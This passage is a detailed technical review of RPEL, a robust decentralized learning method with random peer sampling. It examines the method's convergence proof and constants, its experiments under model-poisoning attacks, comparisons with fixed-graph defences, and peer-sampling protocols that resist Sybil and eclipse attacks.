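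Local momentum can make the damage last longer. The node computes its next gradient at the false model, which attackers can choose so that the gradient is very large, and then adds that gradient to its running average. The gradient's influence takes 22 rounds to fall to a tenth with $\beta=0.9$, and about 230 rounds with $\beta=0.99$, the value El Mrini and colleagues used on CIFAR-10. Meanwhile, the node may keep taking bad steps even though aggregation corrects its model every round.

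This suggests that a network would usually survive an occasional bad sample, and Maric and Abbas likewise stress that violating a robustness condition doesn't necessarily make learning fail. But this isn't a proof, and RPEL's theorem doesn't cover such runs, because it holds "with probability at least $p$" and the remaining runs are those in which $\Gamma$ fails.

The theorem excludes these runs because the robustness coefficient doesn't cover samples with more than $\hat b$ attackers. The error in such a sample has no upper limit, so even a one-in-a-million chance of drawing one lets the attackers make the average error over all possible draws as large as they want. A quick recovery wouldn't solve this, because the theorem bounds each honest node's squared gradient averaged over all rounds. Over 200 rounds, a single gradient of length 1,000 would add 5,000 to that average.

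The analysis could include bad samples only if the algorithm limited the damage they can do. Malinovsky and colleagues do this by clipping at a server, which works as long as the norm of the aggregation rule's output is at most a fixed multiple of the largest input norm. An RPEL node could similarly clip the difference between each received model and its own, but it would have to choose a threshold without knowing which peers are honest, a problem known from ClippedGossip. Otsuka and colleagues instead aggregate stored vectors from all clients, which in RPEL would require each node to keep the last model it pulled from every peer. With 100 nodes and 2-gigabyte models, that is about 200 gigabytes per node, and some of the stored models would be many rounds old.

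## What the convergence theorem proves and which settings it covers

If every sample of peers in a training run contains at most $\hat b$ attackers, RPEL's convergence theorem bounds how far each honest node's model is, on average over the run, from a point where the shared loss is flat. The bound has the right order of magnitude, but it holds only for attacker shares well below those in El Mrini and colleagues' experiments.

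### The assumptions

Apart from the limit on attackers per sample, the theorem needs three assumptions about the honest nodes:

- Every local loss is smooth, which means that its gradient changes by at most $L$ times the distance the model moves: $\|\nabla f_i(x)-\nabla f_i(y)\|\le L\|x-y\|$.
- The noise in a node's stochastic gradient has a variance of at most $\sigma^2$.
- The spread of the honest gradients is at most $G^2$ at every possible model.

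The theorem doesn't require convex losses, so it can apply to neural networks. Strictly speaking, the networks in the experiments violate its smoothness assumption because they use ReLU units, whose slope jumps at zero. This gap between theory and practice is common in deep learning.

The theorem also assumes that the set $H$ of honest nodes is fixed for the whole run, so it doesn't cover attackers who change identities between rounds. El Mrini and colleagues say that RPEL withstands such attackers, which is true of the sampling calculation. But a former attacker would rejoin the honest nodes with a false model and false momentum, and Karimireddy and colleagues showed that memory stops helping when the attackers keep changing.

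### Two errors in one exchange

The proof starts with a single exchange. Let $\bar x$ be the average of the honest models just before it, and $V$ their mean squared distance from that average. Each sample, including the node's own model, contains at least $\hat h=s+1-\hat b$ honest models. Pick $\hat h$ of them at random and call their average $h_i$. If $y_i$ is the node's model after the exchange, its distance from the honest average splits into two errors:

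$$y_i-\bar x=\underbrace{(y_i-h_i)}_{\text{error of the rule}}+\underbrace{(h_i-\bar x)}_{\text{error of sampling}}.$$

In the earlier example of one RPEL round, the rule returned 0.91, the average of the four honest values in the sample, so the rule's error was zero. If the average over all honest nodes was 0.95, the sampling error was −0.04.

The rule's expected squared error is at most $\kappa V$, where $\kappa$ is the rule's robustness coefficient and $V$ measures the spread of all the honest models. The bound holds because the honest models in a random sample are, on average, no more spread out than the full set.

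The sampling error has nothing to do with attackers. It is the ordinary error of estimating an average from a random sample without replacement, and its expected square is $vV$, where

$$v=\frac{|H|-\hat h}{(|H|-1)\,\hat h}.$$

The value of $v$ is at most $1/\hat h$, and it is zero if every node fetches all the models. With 100 nodes, 10 attackers, 15 peers and $\hat b=7$, for example, $\hat h$ is 9 and $v$ is 0.10.

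(The proof simplifies the algorithm slightly by drawing all $s+1$ models at random, although an RPEL node always includes its own. This is harmless. A node's own model biases its sample towards itself, but these biases add up to zero over the honest nodes, and the average squared sampling error stays the same.)

### Why the sampling errors largely cancel

The attackers mainly try to shift the average of the honest models, because a shift in the same direction every round acts like a false gradient. They can push every node the same way, so the aggregation rule's errors don't cancel and can contribute up to $\kappa V$ to the squared shift.

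The sampling errors largely cancel when averaged over the honest nodes, because each node draws its sample independently and its error is as likely to be positive as negative. Averaging $|H|$ independent errors divides their variance by $|H|$, so they contribute $vV/|H|$. In the 100-node example, the variance falls from $0.10\,V$ for one node to about $0.001\,V$ for the average of 90. If all nodes drew the same sample, the errors would not cancel, so the proof doesn't cover correlated peer samplers. Assuming that no sample has too many attackers keeps the draws independent, because the limit applies to each sample separately.

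Adding the two contributions gives the first half of Lemma 5.2 of El Mrini and colleagues. For the other half, they compare two honest nodes. The difference between their new models consists of the rule's error at each node and the difference between their two sample averages. Bounding the square of this sum limits the disagreement that remains. In the notation introduced for MoNNA, with $\alpha$ for the remaining disagreement and $\lambda$ for the shift of the average, the lemma gives

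$$\alpha=6\kappa+6v,\qquad \lambda=\kappa+\frac{v}{|H|}.$$

Neither constant is quite right. To get $\lambda$, the proof adds the two squared errors but omits their cross term, which need not be zero because attackers who see the samples can align the rule's error with the sampling error. Including this term can double $\lambda$. For $\alpha$, the steps of the proof give $3\kappa+3v$, half the printed value. These corrections don't change any order of magnitude, but the smaller $\alpha$ widens the range of settings the theorem covers.

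### From one exchange to a training run

The rest of the proof comes from Farhadkhani and colleagues' proof for MoNNA. If $\alpha$ is below 1, disagreement stays bounded and the average model progresses as in ordinary SGD, apart from a persistent error.

For a learning rate $\eta$ of at most $1/(12L)$, this gives the following bound on the squared gradient at each honest node, averaged over all rounds:

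$$\frac{c_0}{\eta T}+c_2\,\eta L\sigma^2+9c_1 n\,\eta^2L^2(\sigma^2+G^2)+c_3G^2.$$

(One smaller noise term is left out here.) The constant $c_0$ is 12 times the gap between the starting loss and the lowest possible loss. The others depend on $\alpha$ and $\lambda$:

$$c_1=\frac{18\,\alpha(1+\alpha)}{(1-\alpha)^2},\qquad c_3=36\,c_1+27\lambda\,(4c_1+9),$$

and $c_2$ is of order $1/n+\alpha+\lambda$. The four terms have different causes:

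- $c_0/(\eta T)$ is the distance that training still has to cover, and it shrinks with more rounds or larger steps.
- $c_2\eta L\sigma^2$ comes from gradient noise, and it shrinks with smaller steps.
- The term with $\eta^2$ comes from the nodes computing gradients at different models. It contains $n$ because the bound applies to each honest node, and a single node could account for almost all the disagreement.
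- $c_3G^2$ depends on neither $\eta$ nor $T$, so it remains however long the nodes train.

A learning rate that falls roughly as $1/\sqrt T$ balances the first two terms and makes everything except $c_3G^2$ go to zero. The result is Theorem 5.6. (As printed, the theorem ends in $G^3$, but this is a slip. Its derivation in the appendix has $G^2$.) If the aggregation rule has a $\kappa$ of order $\hat b/(s+1)$, Corollary 5.7 reduces the bound to its orders of magnitude:

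$$\varepsilon\in O\!\left(\sqrt{\frac{\hat b+1}{s+1}\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{T}}+\frac{\hat b+1}{s+1}\,G^2\right).$$

When every node fetches all the other nodes' models, $s+1$ equals $n$ and $\hat b$ can equal $b$. The part of the bound that shrinks with $T$ then matches the best known rate, even compared with methods that use a trusted server.

The "+1" in the numerators comes from the sampling error. Because of it, the bound leaves an error of order $G^2/(s+1)$ even with no attackers. But de Vos and colleagues proved that the error of Epidemic Learning goes to zero, so the lasting error without attackers is probably a product of the proof, which treats random sampling errors almost as if an attacker had chosen them.

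El Mrini and colleagues ran an attack-free test on FEMNIST with 30 nodes and 6 peers each. With plain averaging, $\kappa$ is zero and $\alpha$ is 0.68, so the condition $\alpha<1$ holds, but $c_3$ is about 7,300. If a node ignored everyone else and trained until its own gradient was zero, the gradient of the shared loss would typically have a squared length of about $G^2$. A bound of $7{,}300\,G^2$ is therefore far too weak to show that the nodes gain anything from working together.

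### How the guarantee compares with a server's

FedRo is the closest server method. The lasting part of its bound, which Allouah and colleagues proved in 2024, is

$$165\,\kappa\left(\frac{\sigma^2}{K}+6G^2\right),$$

where $K$ is the number of local steps. RPEL's lasting error has no $\sigma^2$, which is its main theoretical advantage over FedRo.

Local momentum averages out the noise in the nodes' steps, so their models disagree less. This reduces the attackers' influence, which is proportional to the disagreement. In their 2023 proof for a server that receives updates from every client, Allouah and colleagues set the momentum coefficient to $\beta=\sqrt{1-24\eta L}$, where $\eta$ is the learning rate. If $\eta L$ is 1/2,400, $\beta$ is about 0.995, and momentum cuts the variance of independent noise to about 1/400. As the learning rate falls further, $\beta$ approaches 1 and the remaining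 noise goes to zero.

FedRo's clients take part too rarely to use momentum. This leaves a gap between FedRo's error and the best possible error, which Allouah and colleagues described as an open problem in 2024.

RPEL's bound has no $\sigma^2$ term, but it can still be larger than FedRo's. Since $c_1$ is at least $18\alpha$, and $\alpha$ is at least $6\kappa$, RPEL's coefficient for $G^2$, $c_3$, is always above $4{,}100\,\kappa$, while FedRo's is $990\,\kappa$. With the same $\kappa$, RPEL's proven error can be smaller only if $\sigma^2/K$, the noise left after the local steps, is more than 19 times $G^2$, which measures the differences between the nodes' data. For a server that communicates with every client and uses momentum, the coefficient for $G^2$ is only $36\,\kappa$.

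El Mrini and colleagues also note that RPEL's lasting error matches the lower bound of order $(b/n)G^2$. The match holds only up to constants, which are enormous. The orders agree because, by Lemma 4.1, a large enough sample makes $\hat b/(s+1)$ at most a constant times $b/n$, and with at least one attacker the "+1" can at most double the result.

With 100,000 nodes, 1% of them attackers, 200 rounds and 99% confidence, Lemma 4.1 requires 6,840 peers per node. Direct calculation shows that $\hat b$ can then be set to 122, so the rule must withstand an attacker share of 1.8%. With the proven $\kappa$ of the trimmed mean, $c_3$ is about 9,600, although $b/n$ is 0.01. Adding nearest-neighbour mixing (NNM), as in the experiments, raises $c_3$ to about 2.2 million because its proven constants are worse. Even with the lowest $\kappa$ any rule can have, $c_3$ would be 112.

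The match also holds only with high probability, because the theorem gives no bound for runs in which a node samples more than $\hat b$ attackers.

### The attacker shares that the theorem allows

The proof needs $\alpha<1$, which El Mrini and colleagues simplify to

$$\kappa+\frac{1}{\hat h}<\frac16.$$

No rule can have a $\kappa$ below $\hat b/(m-2\hat b)$, where $m=s+1$ is the number of models it combines. Write $q$ for the effective adversarial fraction $\hat b/m$. The condition then requires at least

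$$\frac{q}{1-2q}<\frac16,\qquad\text{so}\qquad q<\frac18.$$

The effective fraction must therefore stay below 12.5% even with a perfect rule and a very large sample. In a small sample, the $1/\hat h$ term lowers this limit further. With six peers, tolerating one attacker among seven models gives an effective fraction of 14%, which is too high.

For rules whose $\kappa$ is known, the limit is much lower. The proven $\kappa$ of the trimmed mean is small enough only if $q$ is below 2.6%. Applying NNM before a rule changes its $\kappa$ to $(\kappa+1) \cdot 8q/(1-q)$, which is at least 1/6 for any rule once $q$ reaches 1/49. For NNM followed by the trimmed mean, the limit is about 1.8%.

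Sampling more peers helps only up to a point, because the effective fraction always exceeds the attackers' share of the network. If 10% of the nodes are attackers, no sample size satisfies the condition with the trimmed mean's proven $\kappa$. If 1% are attackers, each node in the 100,000-node network must sample about 2,100 peers to satisfy it. That is far less traffic than all-to-all exchange, so the theorem covers some large networks with few attackers, but the experiments used small networks with many attackers.

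The table lists the main runs, assuming the smallest $\kappa$ that any rule could have. For the theorem to cover a run, the sum in the last column would have to be below 0.167.

| Run | Attackers the rule must withstand | Smallest possible κ | 1/ĥ | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 100 nodes, 15 peers | 7 of 16 | 3.5 | 0.11 | 3.61 |
| MNIST, 30 nodes, 15 peers | 6 of 16 | 1.5 | 0.10 | 1.60 |
| CIFAR-10, 20 nodes, 6 peers | 3 of 7 | 3.0 | 0.25 | 3.25 |
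| CIFAR-10, 20 nodes, all 19 peers | 3 of 20 | 0.21 | 0.06 | 0.27 |

All four runs violate the condition, including the one without random sampling. In the CIFAR-10 run with six peers, $1/\hat h$ is so large that the condition would fail even if $\kappa$ were zero. The condition fails by a larger margin with proven constants. For the MNIST run with 100 nodes, the bound on $\kappa$ for NNM and the trimmed mean is 594, but the condition requires $\kappa$ to be less than 0.06.

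### What follows for the experiments

The condition $\alpha<1$ is sufficient for convergence, so violating it doesn't mean training will fail. Lemma 5.2 gives only an upper limit on how much disagreement survives, and when that limit is above 1, disagreement could grow or shrink. MoNNA's experiments also succeeded outside the settings covered by its theorem.

Part of the gap comes from loose steps in the proof. With $3\kappa+3v$ in place of the printed $\alpha$, the highest possible effective fraction rises from 1/8 to 1/5. A more careful way of combining the two errors gives

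$$\alpha\le(\sqrt\kappa+\sqrt v)^2.$$

This holds because the new models are at least as close to their own average as to the old average, and the root mean square of a sum is at most the sum of the root mean squares. It allows any $\kappa$ below 1 if the sample is large enough, which raises the limit to 1/3. The all-to-all run could then pass with a rule that has a low enough $\kappa$, though the trimmed mean's proven $\kappa$ for 3 attackers among 20 is 1.56. The runs with random samples would still fail because their effective fractions are between 38% and 44%.

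The lemma is also pessimistic because it treats every sample as if it contained $\hat b$ attackers. In the MNIST run with 100 nodes, where $\hat b = 7$, a node draws 1.5 attackers on average and draws seven or more only about once in 24,000 samples. An analysis that averaged over the number of attackers actually drawn could give a better bound. But it couldn't just replace 7 with 1.5, because a rule set to withstand seven attackers discards a lot of honest information even when it receives no false models.

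Gaucher and colleagues previously improved the analysis of MoNNA's averaging rule, without changing the rule, and raised the share of attackers its guarantee covers in a fully connected network from one eleventh to one ninth.

No comparable improvement for RPEL appears to have followed by late 2026. Sadegh Farhadkhani's doctoral thesis of November 2025 has the same title as the RPEL paper, but its abstract presents MoNNA and Epidemic Learning as its two algorithms for training without a server. In *Improving the Robustness-Utility Trade-off in Decentralized Learning over Sparse Networks* (2026), Li, Cao and Song study faster convergence in sparse networks, but not random pulling. In such networks, the slow initial phase of earlier robust methods can grow with the sixth power of the inverse spectral gap.

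But better analysis can't close the whole gap, because an honest majority in every sample is not enough to make disagreement shrink. For example, suppose 100 of 1,000 nodes are attackers and each node pulls from 24 peers, the number that earlier gave an honest majority in every sample with 99% probability. Each node combines 25 models and has to withstand 12 attackers. Suppose also that each model has a single parameter, which is 0 in 450 of the honest models and 1 in the other 450.

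If the attackers also send only zeros and ones, NNM followed by the trimmed mean becomes a majority vote. A node that sees at least 13 ones moves to 1, and otherwise it moves to 0. A typical node has two or three attackers in its sample. In more than a third of the samples, the honest votes are so close that the attackers decide the result. The other honest nodes split about evenly between 0 and 1, with a small random imbalance. The attackers know all the samples and can send each node a different value, so they can correct the imbalance and make exactly 450 honest nodes end at 0 and 450 at 1. By repeating this in every round, they can keep the disagreement from ever shrinking.

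So no proof can establish $\alpha<1$ for this rule in this setting, even though only a tenth of the nodes are attackers. A larger sample would help because it lowers the effective fraction of attackers and lets the rule keep more honest models instead of returning only the middle value.

The example doesn't show that training fails, because honest nodes start from the same model. The attackers would first have to split them into two equal groups, then keep the groups apart while every node continues to learn. When models are clustered around a common centre, the same rule quickly pulls them together. A proof for effective fractions close to one half would have to show that training keeps the models in such a cluster. So far, the evidence that it does is experimental.

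## What the experiments with random pulling found

The convergence theorem covers none of the main test runs, so the evidence for RPEL at high attacker shares comes from how well the trained models performed. El Mrini and colleagues trained small image classifiers on 20 to 100 nodes simulated on one server with two graphics cards. With RPEL, the models kept learning under every attack the team tried.

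### The test settings

The table lists the main settings with attackers. The last column gives the chance that at least one sample during training lacks an honest majority.

| Data | Nodes | Attackers | Peers per node | Rounds | Model parameters | Chance of a bad sample |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 100 | 10 | 15 | 200 | 176,000 | 2.6% |
| MNIST | 30 | 6 | 15 | 200 | 176,000 | 0 |
| CIFAR-10 | 20 | 3 | 6 | 2,000 | 1.3 million | 0 |
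| FEMNIST | 30 | 3 | 6 | 500 | 2.4 million | 0 |

Only the first setting depends on luck in sampling, because in the others each node samples at least twice as many peers as there are attackers. The experiments are therefore weak evidence of how well RPEL recovers from a bad sample.

El Mrini and colleagues varied the nodes' data by using a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random proportions, to decide how much of each class a node gets. Lower values of its concentration parameter make the mixes more uneven. They set it to 1 for MNIST, which typically gives a node about 29% of its images from its most common digit and 1% from its rarest. For CIFAR-10 they set it to 10, so the most common class supplies about 15% of a node's images, close to the 10% of an even split.

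Every honest node used nearest-neighbour mixing followed by the trimmed mean. Whenever an honest node sampled attackers, the attackers used the honest models in its sample and its aggregation rule to compute a false model for that node alone. They computed this model by sign flipping, *Fall of Empires* or *A Little Is Enough*. A separate set of runs used the Dissensus attack.

These attackers know a lot, but few of them appear in a typical sample. In the CIFAR-10 setting with six peers, the rule has to withstand three attackers among seven models, an effective adversarial fraction of 43%. However, 30% of samples contain no attackers, 48% contain one, 20% contain two and only 2% contain all three. A good result in this setting therefore shows that RPEL copes with three attackers in an occasional sample, but not whether it would cope with three in every sample.

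### Accuracy with few peers

On CIFAR-10, nodes that pulled models from six peers reached close to 75% accuracy under all three attacks, about the same as when every node pulled from all 19 others. At four bytes per parameter, each node downloads about 63 gigabytes over the whole run with six peers, compared with 199 gigabytes with all 19.

The run with 19 peers is RPEL with the largest possible sample. Since the aggregation rule and the attacks are the same, the comparison isolates the effect of sampling. It doesn't show how RPEL compares with other all-to-all algorithms, such as MoNNA or LEARN.

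Sampling did somewhat surprisingly little harm. With 20 models and three possible attackers, nearest-neighbour mixing averages each model with its 16 nearest others, which removes much of the noise, but with seven models it averages each with only three others. De Vos and colleagues found a small disadvantage for Epidemic Learning, even without attackers. Their nodes held very different data, so a similar gap might appear in RPEL if its nodes' data differed more.

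El Mrini and colleagues partly tested this by repeating the CIFAR-10 runs with concentration parameters of 1 and 0.5. At 0.5, about 38% of a typical node's images come from one class. They report that RPEL still performed well and remained robust with both 6 and 19 peers. The paper shows its results as curves, with no table of final accuracies, so it is hard to say how much the more uneven data reduced accuracy.

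The RPEL paper describes the method's accuracy on MNIST as very high under all three attacks, with both 30 and 100 nodes. It probably helped that the nodes' data differed only moderately. In the server tests by Allouah and colleagues, accuracy with the same aggregation rule fell to 79% when the mixes of digits were much more uneven.

In another set of CIFAR-10 runs, each node took three SGD steps between exchanges instead of one. The nodes reached 75% accuracy in far fewer rounds, and pulling from six peers again worked about as well as pulling from all 19. With three local steps and six peers, each node downloads two models per SGD step, compared with 19 when it takes one local step and pulls from all peers. Taking more local steps is probably the easiest way to cut RPEL's traffic further, although RPEL's convergence proof assumes one step per round.

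The FEMNIST runs, which involve 62 classes of characters, led to the same conclusions.

### Random peers against fixed neighbours at equal traffic

A node could also use the same amount of traffic to communicate with a fixed set of neighbours, so El Mrini and colleagues compared RPEL with three robust rules for fixed graphs: CS+, GTS and the practical version of ClippedGossip.

In RPEL, $n$ nodes pull $s$ models each, so $ns$ models move in a round. A link in a fixed graph carries one model in each direction, so a graph with $ns/2$ links moves the same number. El Mrini and colleagues built such a graph by drawing a random tree that connected all the nodes, then adding random links until there were $ns/2$. With 20 nodes each pulling from six peers, the matching graph has 60 links, or six neighbours per node on average.

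Under the *A Little Is Enough* and Dissensus attacks, RPEL was more robust than the methods on fixed graphs for the same traffic. Its lead was largest when $s$ was small and the graph therefore sparse. The honest node with the lowest final accuracy also did consistently better under RPEL than on the fixed graphs.

The worst node's result matters because a hospital that joins such a network cares about its own model, not the average. It is also indirect evidence on whether training keeps the honest models close together, which the theory leaves open. El Mrini and colleagues report accuracies rather than distances between models, but if the models had drifted far apart, some nodes would probably have done much worse than the average.

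Changing peers is a likely reason for the difference, because over hundreds of rounds all honest nodes in RPEL sample about the same number of attackers.

### How fair the comparison was

Some choices put the fixed graphs at a disadvantage. For example, random links leave some nodes with few neighbours. In a graph with 20 nodes and 60 links, the least connected node typically has only two or three neighbours, while every RPEL node receives six models.

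The rival methods also require a limit on how many of a node's neighbours may be attackers, and El Mrini and colleagues set it to RPEL's $\hat b$, which is 3 for 20 nodes and six peers. GTS then drops the three neighbours whose models differ most from the node's own, so a node with three neighbours or fewer uses none of their models. CS+ shortens longer differences to the length of the sixth-longest, but about 40% of the nodes have fewer than six neighbours, so they have no sixth-longest difference. These problems become less serious as the graph gets denser, which may explain part of RPEL's large lead on sparse graphs. The rivals would have been stronger baselines on a graph in which every node has exactly six neighbours.

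In larger networks, $\hat b$ is also higher than a fixed graph with randomly placed attackers usually needs. For 100 nodes with 15 peers each, $\hat b$ is 7 because it has to cover the worst of RPEL's 18,000 samples, whereas a fixed graph is drawn only once. In a fixed graph with 750 random links and 10 attackers, the honest node with the most attackers among its neighbours usually has four or five, so a limit of 7 makes the rival methods discard or shorten more honest models than they need to.

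El Mrini and colleagues defend their choice by pointing out that if attackers could choose their positions, the limit would have to rise further, to $b$ (here 10), which would reduce the rivals' accuracy much more.

The theoretical guarantees for the competing methods also don't cover these graphs. With four attackers around one honest node, the guarantee for CS+ requires the honest subgraph's algebraic connectivity $\mu_2$ to exceed 16. But $\mu_2$ can be at most slightly larger than the smallest number of honest neighbours of any honest node, and in the 100-node example even the average number is only 13.5.

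In their experiments, Gaucher and colleagues built the honest subgraph first and then attached the attackers, so they could choose how well connected the honest nodes were. El Mrini and colleagues consider their own procedure more realistic, because nobody knows in advance which nodes will be attackers. RPEL's theorem doesn't cover its main runs either, so neither group's method had a guarantee in those runs.

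RPEL draws new peers every round, but it also uses a different aggregation rule from the three baselines, which combines nearest-neighbour mixing with the trimmed mean. None of the baselines uses this rule with fixed neighbours, so the results don't show how much of RPEL's lead comes from changing peers.

Other choices favoured the fixed graphs. The experiments placed attackers at random, although a real attacker may be able to choose which nodes to corrupt. Gabrielli and Tolomei warn that a defence can appear effective just because the attackers in the test were poorly placed. This concern applies only to the fixed graphs, since positions don't matter in RPEL.

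The comparison also left out the Spectral Heterogeneity attack, which had damaged GTS and ClippedGossip more than either attack used here. It targets the weakest connection in a graph, and RPEL has no permanent weakest connection.

Finally, RPEL's nodes may contact any other node, which gives it an advantage even in a comparison at equal traffic. Allowing this is reasonable when the nodes are connected over the internet.

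The finding that random peers do better than fixed ones at equal traffic is credible. De Vos and colleagues found the same when all nodes were honest and both setups used plain averaging. The size of the advantage under attack is uncertain, because the settings used for the competing methods may account for much of it.

### The gap between 100 nodes and 100,000

El Mrini and colleagues trained models on networks of at most 100 nodes. Their simulation of 100,000 nodes trained no models, so it shows how often honest nodes keep a majority but not how accurate their models would be.

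According to the paper, training tens of thousands of nodes would take too much computing power, but a run could still use far more than 100. A run with 1,000 nodes and the small MNIST model would need 180,000 local SGD steps over 200 rounds, ten times as many as the 100-node run, and a single server could probably handle that. Such a run would be valuable because random sampling saves the most traffic in large networks. In a 20-node network, a node that pulls from six peers still contacts almost a third of the others.

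The models were small too. The largest had 2.4 million parameters, about 400 times fewer than a model with a billion.

El Mrini and colleagues repeated each MNIST and FEMNIST run with two random seeds and each CIFAR-10 run with three. That may be enough to show that training doesn't collapse, but it is a small sample for comparing worst nodes, because the result depends heavily on which graph and attacker positions are drawn. Small samples are common in this field. Gaucher and colleagues, for example, used 16 to 26 honest nodes and a single seed in their training runs.

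None of the three comparison methods has nodes train alone, either, so it is unclear how much an honest node gains from joining the network. This matters in practice because the theorem's error bound is too weak to show any gain.

### Attacks that nobody has tried on RPEL

All the attacks in these experiments are general ones except Dissensus, which was designed for gossip on a graph. Gaucher and colleagues point out that a robust rule removes a badly designed attack, and training then proceeds as if there were no attackers. High accuracy may therefore mean that the attack was weak.

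An attack designed for RPEL could exploit its small samples, for instance by trying to split the honest nodes into two groups, as in the earlier example with 1,000 nodes. It is unknown whether attackers could create such a split during real training.

The experiments also didn't cover backdoors, which wouldn't show up in these results because they leave ordinary accuracy almost unchanged. Gabrielli and Tolomei found that a backdoor on a ring weakened within a few links of its source. In RPEL, distance doesn't protect honest nodes in this way, since any of them may pull directly from an attacker in any round. Robust aggregation may not help either, because in Gabrielli and Tolomei's tests on fixed graphs, the backdoor was sometimes more successful under the robust rule BALANCE than under plain averaging.

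### Related tests in 2026

No replication or larger test of RPEL appears to have come out by late 2026, though researchers have tested other designs on more nodes. *OpenCLAW-Nexus* (2026) describes a reputation system in which nodes evaluate each other's models on public test data. Its experiments used 200 nodes, of which 100 trained in each round. With a fifth of the nodes sending reversed gradients, the system reached 72.6% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 71.4% for BALANCE. These results aren't comparable with RPEL's 75%, partly because the nodes added noise to protect their data. Unlike RPEL, the method also needs test data that everyone trusts.

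*Trust-Aware Topology Learning for Dynamic Decentralized Federated Learning under Adversaries* (2026) addresses networks whose links change over time. It notes that robust aggregation usually begins only after an attacker has become a node's neighbour, and it proposes that nodes consider trust when choosing neighbours. In RPEL, by contrast, nodes choose peers without using anything they have learned about them. This gives attackers no reputation to manipulate, but a node may keep pulling from a peer that has sent it false models many times.

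In all of RPEL's experiments, the simulation drew each node's peers uniformly from the full list of nodes. On a real network without such a list, attackers can try to interfere with the draw. *GRANITE* (2025) addresses this problem for gossip learning.

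## When attackers manipulate the choice of peers, 2008 to 2026

El Mrini and colleagues assume that every node draws its peers uniformly from all the others. In an open network, however, nodes learn each other's addresses from messages, which attackers can also send.

Suppose a tenth of the nodes in a large network are attackers, and each node starts with a random list of addresses. In every round, a node picks a random peer from its list and replaces the list with that peer's. Attackers hand over lists that contain only attackers. A node therefore gets an honest address only if both the peer and the address on the peer's list are honest, so the honest share squares every round, falling from 90% to 81%, 66%, 43%, 19% and 3%. After two rounds, an RPEL node that samples 15 peers from its list lacks an honest majority in about one sample in ten. If it sampled uniformly from the whole network,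 that would happen in about one sample in 30,000. Real protocols keep part of the old list, which slows the decline but doesn't stop it.

### Hub, eclipse and Sybil attacks

In a hub attack, attackers flood the network with their own addresses so that they appear on far more peer lists than the same number of honest nodes would. An eclipse attack fills one victim's whole peer list with attackers, who then control everything the victim receives. Both attacks work with a fixed number of attacking nodes.

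In a Sybil attack, one attacker registers many identities. Sampling peers uniformly doesn't help, because the false identities raise the attacker's share of the network. If one person adds 8,100 false nodes to 900 honest ones, a uniform sample will be 90% false on average. In *BASALT*, Auvolat, Bromberg and colleagues (2021) distinguish two sources of such identities. An institution may own millions of internet addresses in a limited number of blocks, while a botnet consists of fewer infected machines scattered across the internet.

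### Samples that repetition cannot bias

Brahms, which Bortnikov and colleagues published in 2008, protects part of each node's list with min-wise hashing. The node gives each slot of a sample its own random hash function, which turns every identifier into a random-looking number. The slot keeps the identifier with the lowest number so far. A repeated identifier produces the same number, so attackers gain nothing by repeating theirs. If a node has seen 90 honest identifiers once each and 10 attackers' identifiers 1,000 times each, attackers account for 99% of the messages but have only a 10% chance of holding a given slot.

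This sample makes up only part of the list a node uses. According to *AUPE* (Mukam, Bruneau-Queyreix and Réveillère, 2026), Brahms combines it with addresses that other nodes have pushed and addresses from lists the node has pulled. To limit flooding, Brahms makes the sender do some work for each push, such as solving a small puzzle. A node that still receives more pushes than expected keeps its old list for that round. Pulled lists are harder to defend because even honest peers pass on attackers' addresses. Mukam and colleagues simulated 10,000 nodes, 26% of them attackers, with the three parts weighted equally. Attackers filled 92% of the pushed part, 96% of the pulled part and 77% of the list overall.

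BASALT, published in 2021 and revised in 2023, chooses a node's entire peer list by hashing. Each slot in the list has a random ranking function and holds the best-ranked address seen so far. Nodes keep exchanging lists to find better matches, and they periodically release some slots' addresses as a random sample and give those slots new ranking functions. A node also counts how often it receives each address on its list and contacts the least frequent ones first, so an attacker who floods the network gets fewer requests.

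A slot is vulnerable when it gets a new ranking function, because the node refills it from its current list. If attackers dominate that list, they probably get the slot too.

### Why one honest peer is not enough

These protocols were designed mainly to spread messages. For that purpose, a node with 19 attackers and one honest peer on its list is safe enough, because the honest peer delivers the message and a digital signature shows that it is genuine. But a signature on a model proves only who sent it, so a node with 19 false models, one honest model and its own cannot tell which to trust.

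RPEL needs a limit on the attackers in every sample, so a low average share isn't enough either. If attackers fill a node's whole sample in one round out of ten and stay out of the other nine, their average share is 10%, but in that one round they can move the node's model anywhere.

RPEL would probably recover from a single bad sample, but a flood can give many nodes bad samples in the same round, which may leave too few sound models to correct the others. *Secure Decentralized Federated Learning via Gossip and Virtual Voting* (2026) describes the same danger in an asynchronous method with plain averaging. Once a node has averaged in a poisoned update, later exchanges spread its effect to other nodes.

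### GRANITE's growing list of identifiers

*GRANITE*, which Belal, Maouche and colleagues published in April 2025, six months before RPEL, combines protected peer sampling with robust aggregation. In each round, a node does the following:

1. It sends its current list of $s$ peers to one of them and fetches the list of another.
2. It adds all the identifiers it receives to a history that never shrinks.
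3. It gives its slots new hash functions and fills each slot with the identifier from the whole history that has the lowest hash.
4. It pulls models from these peers, estimates how many of them may be attackers, and aggregates with a threshold based on that estimate.

The important difference from BASALT is the third step, where a new slot draws on every identifier the node has ever seen. A flood can put all $b$ attackers into this history immediately, but it can't add more than $b$, so the attackers' share falls as honest identifiers keep arriving.

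To calculate how fast it falls, Belal and colleagues assume the worst start, in which every honest node already knows all $b$ attackers. Let $C(t)$ be the expected number of honest identifiers a node knows after $t$ rounds, and $\alpha$ the number of honest identifiers that arrive per round, repeats included. An arriving identifier is new with probability $(|H|-C)/|H|$, so

$$\frac{dC}{dt}=\alpha\,\frac{|H|-C}{|H|}.$$

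The solution, and the resulting attacker share $B(t)$, are

$$C(t)=|H|-\big(|H|-C(0)\big)\,e^{-\alpha t/|H|},\qquad B(t)=\frac{b}{b+C(t)}.$$

The arrival rate follows from the initial honest share of the history, $h_0=C(0)/(C(0)+b)$. A pulled list contributes $s h_0^2$ honest identifiers, since both the peer and the entries on its list must be honest. Pushes from honest nodes contribute another $s h_0|H|/(n-1)$.

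For 300 nodes, 30 of them attackers, with 20 peers and 30 random starting addresses per node, $\alpha$ is about 13. The bound $B(t)$ starts at 53%, falls to 14% after 20 rounds and is just under 11% after 50. With 90 attackers, it starts at 81% and is still 55% after 20 rounds and 34% after 100. Belal and colleagues call this exponential decay. The number of honest nodes still missing from the history does decay exponentially, but the attackers' share levels off at their true share of the network.

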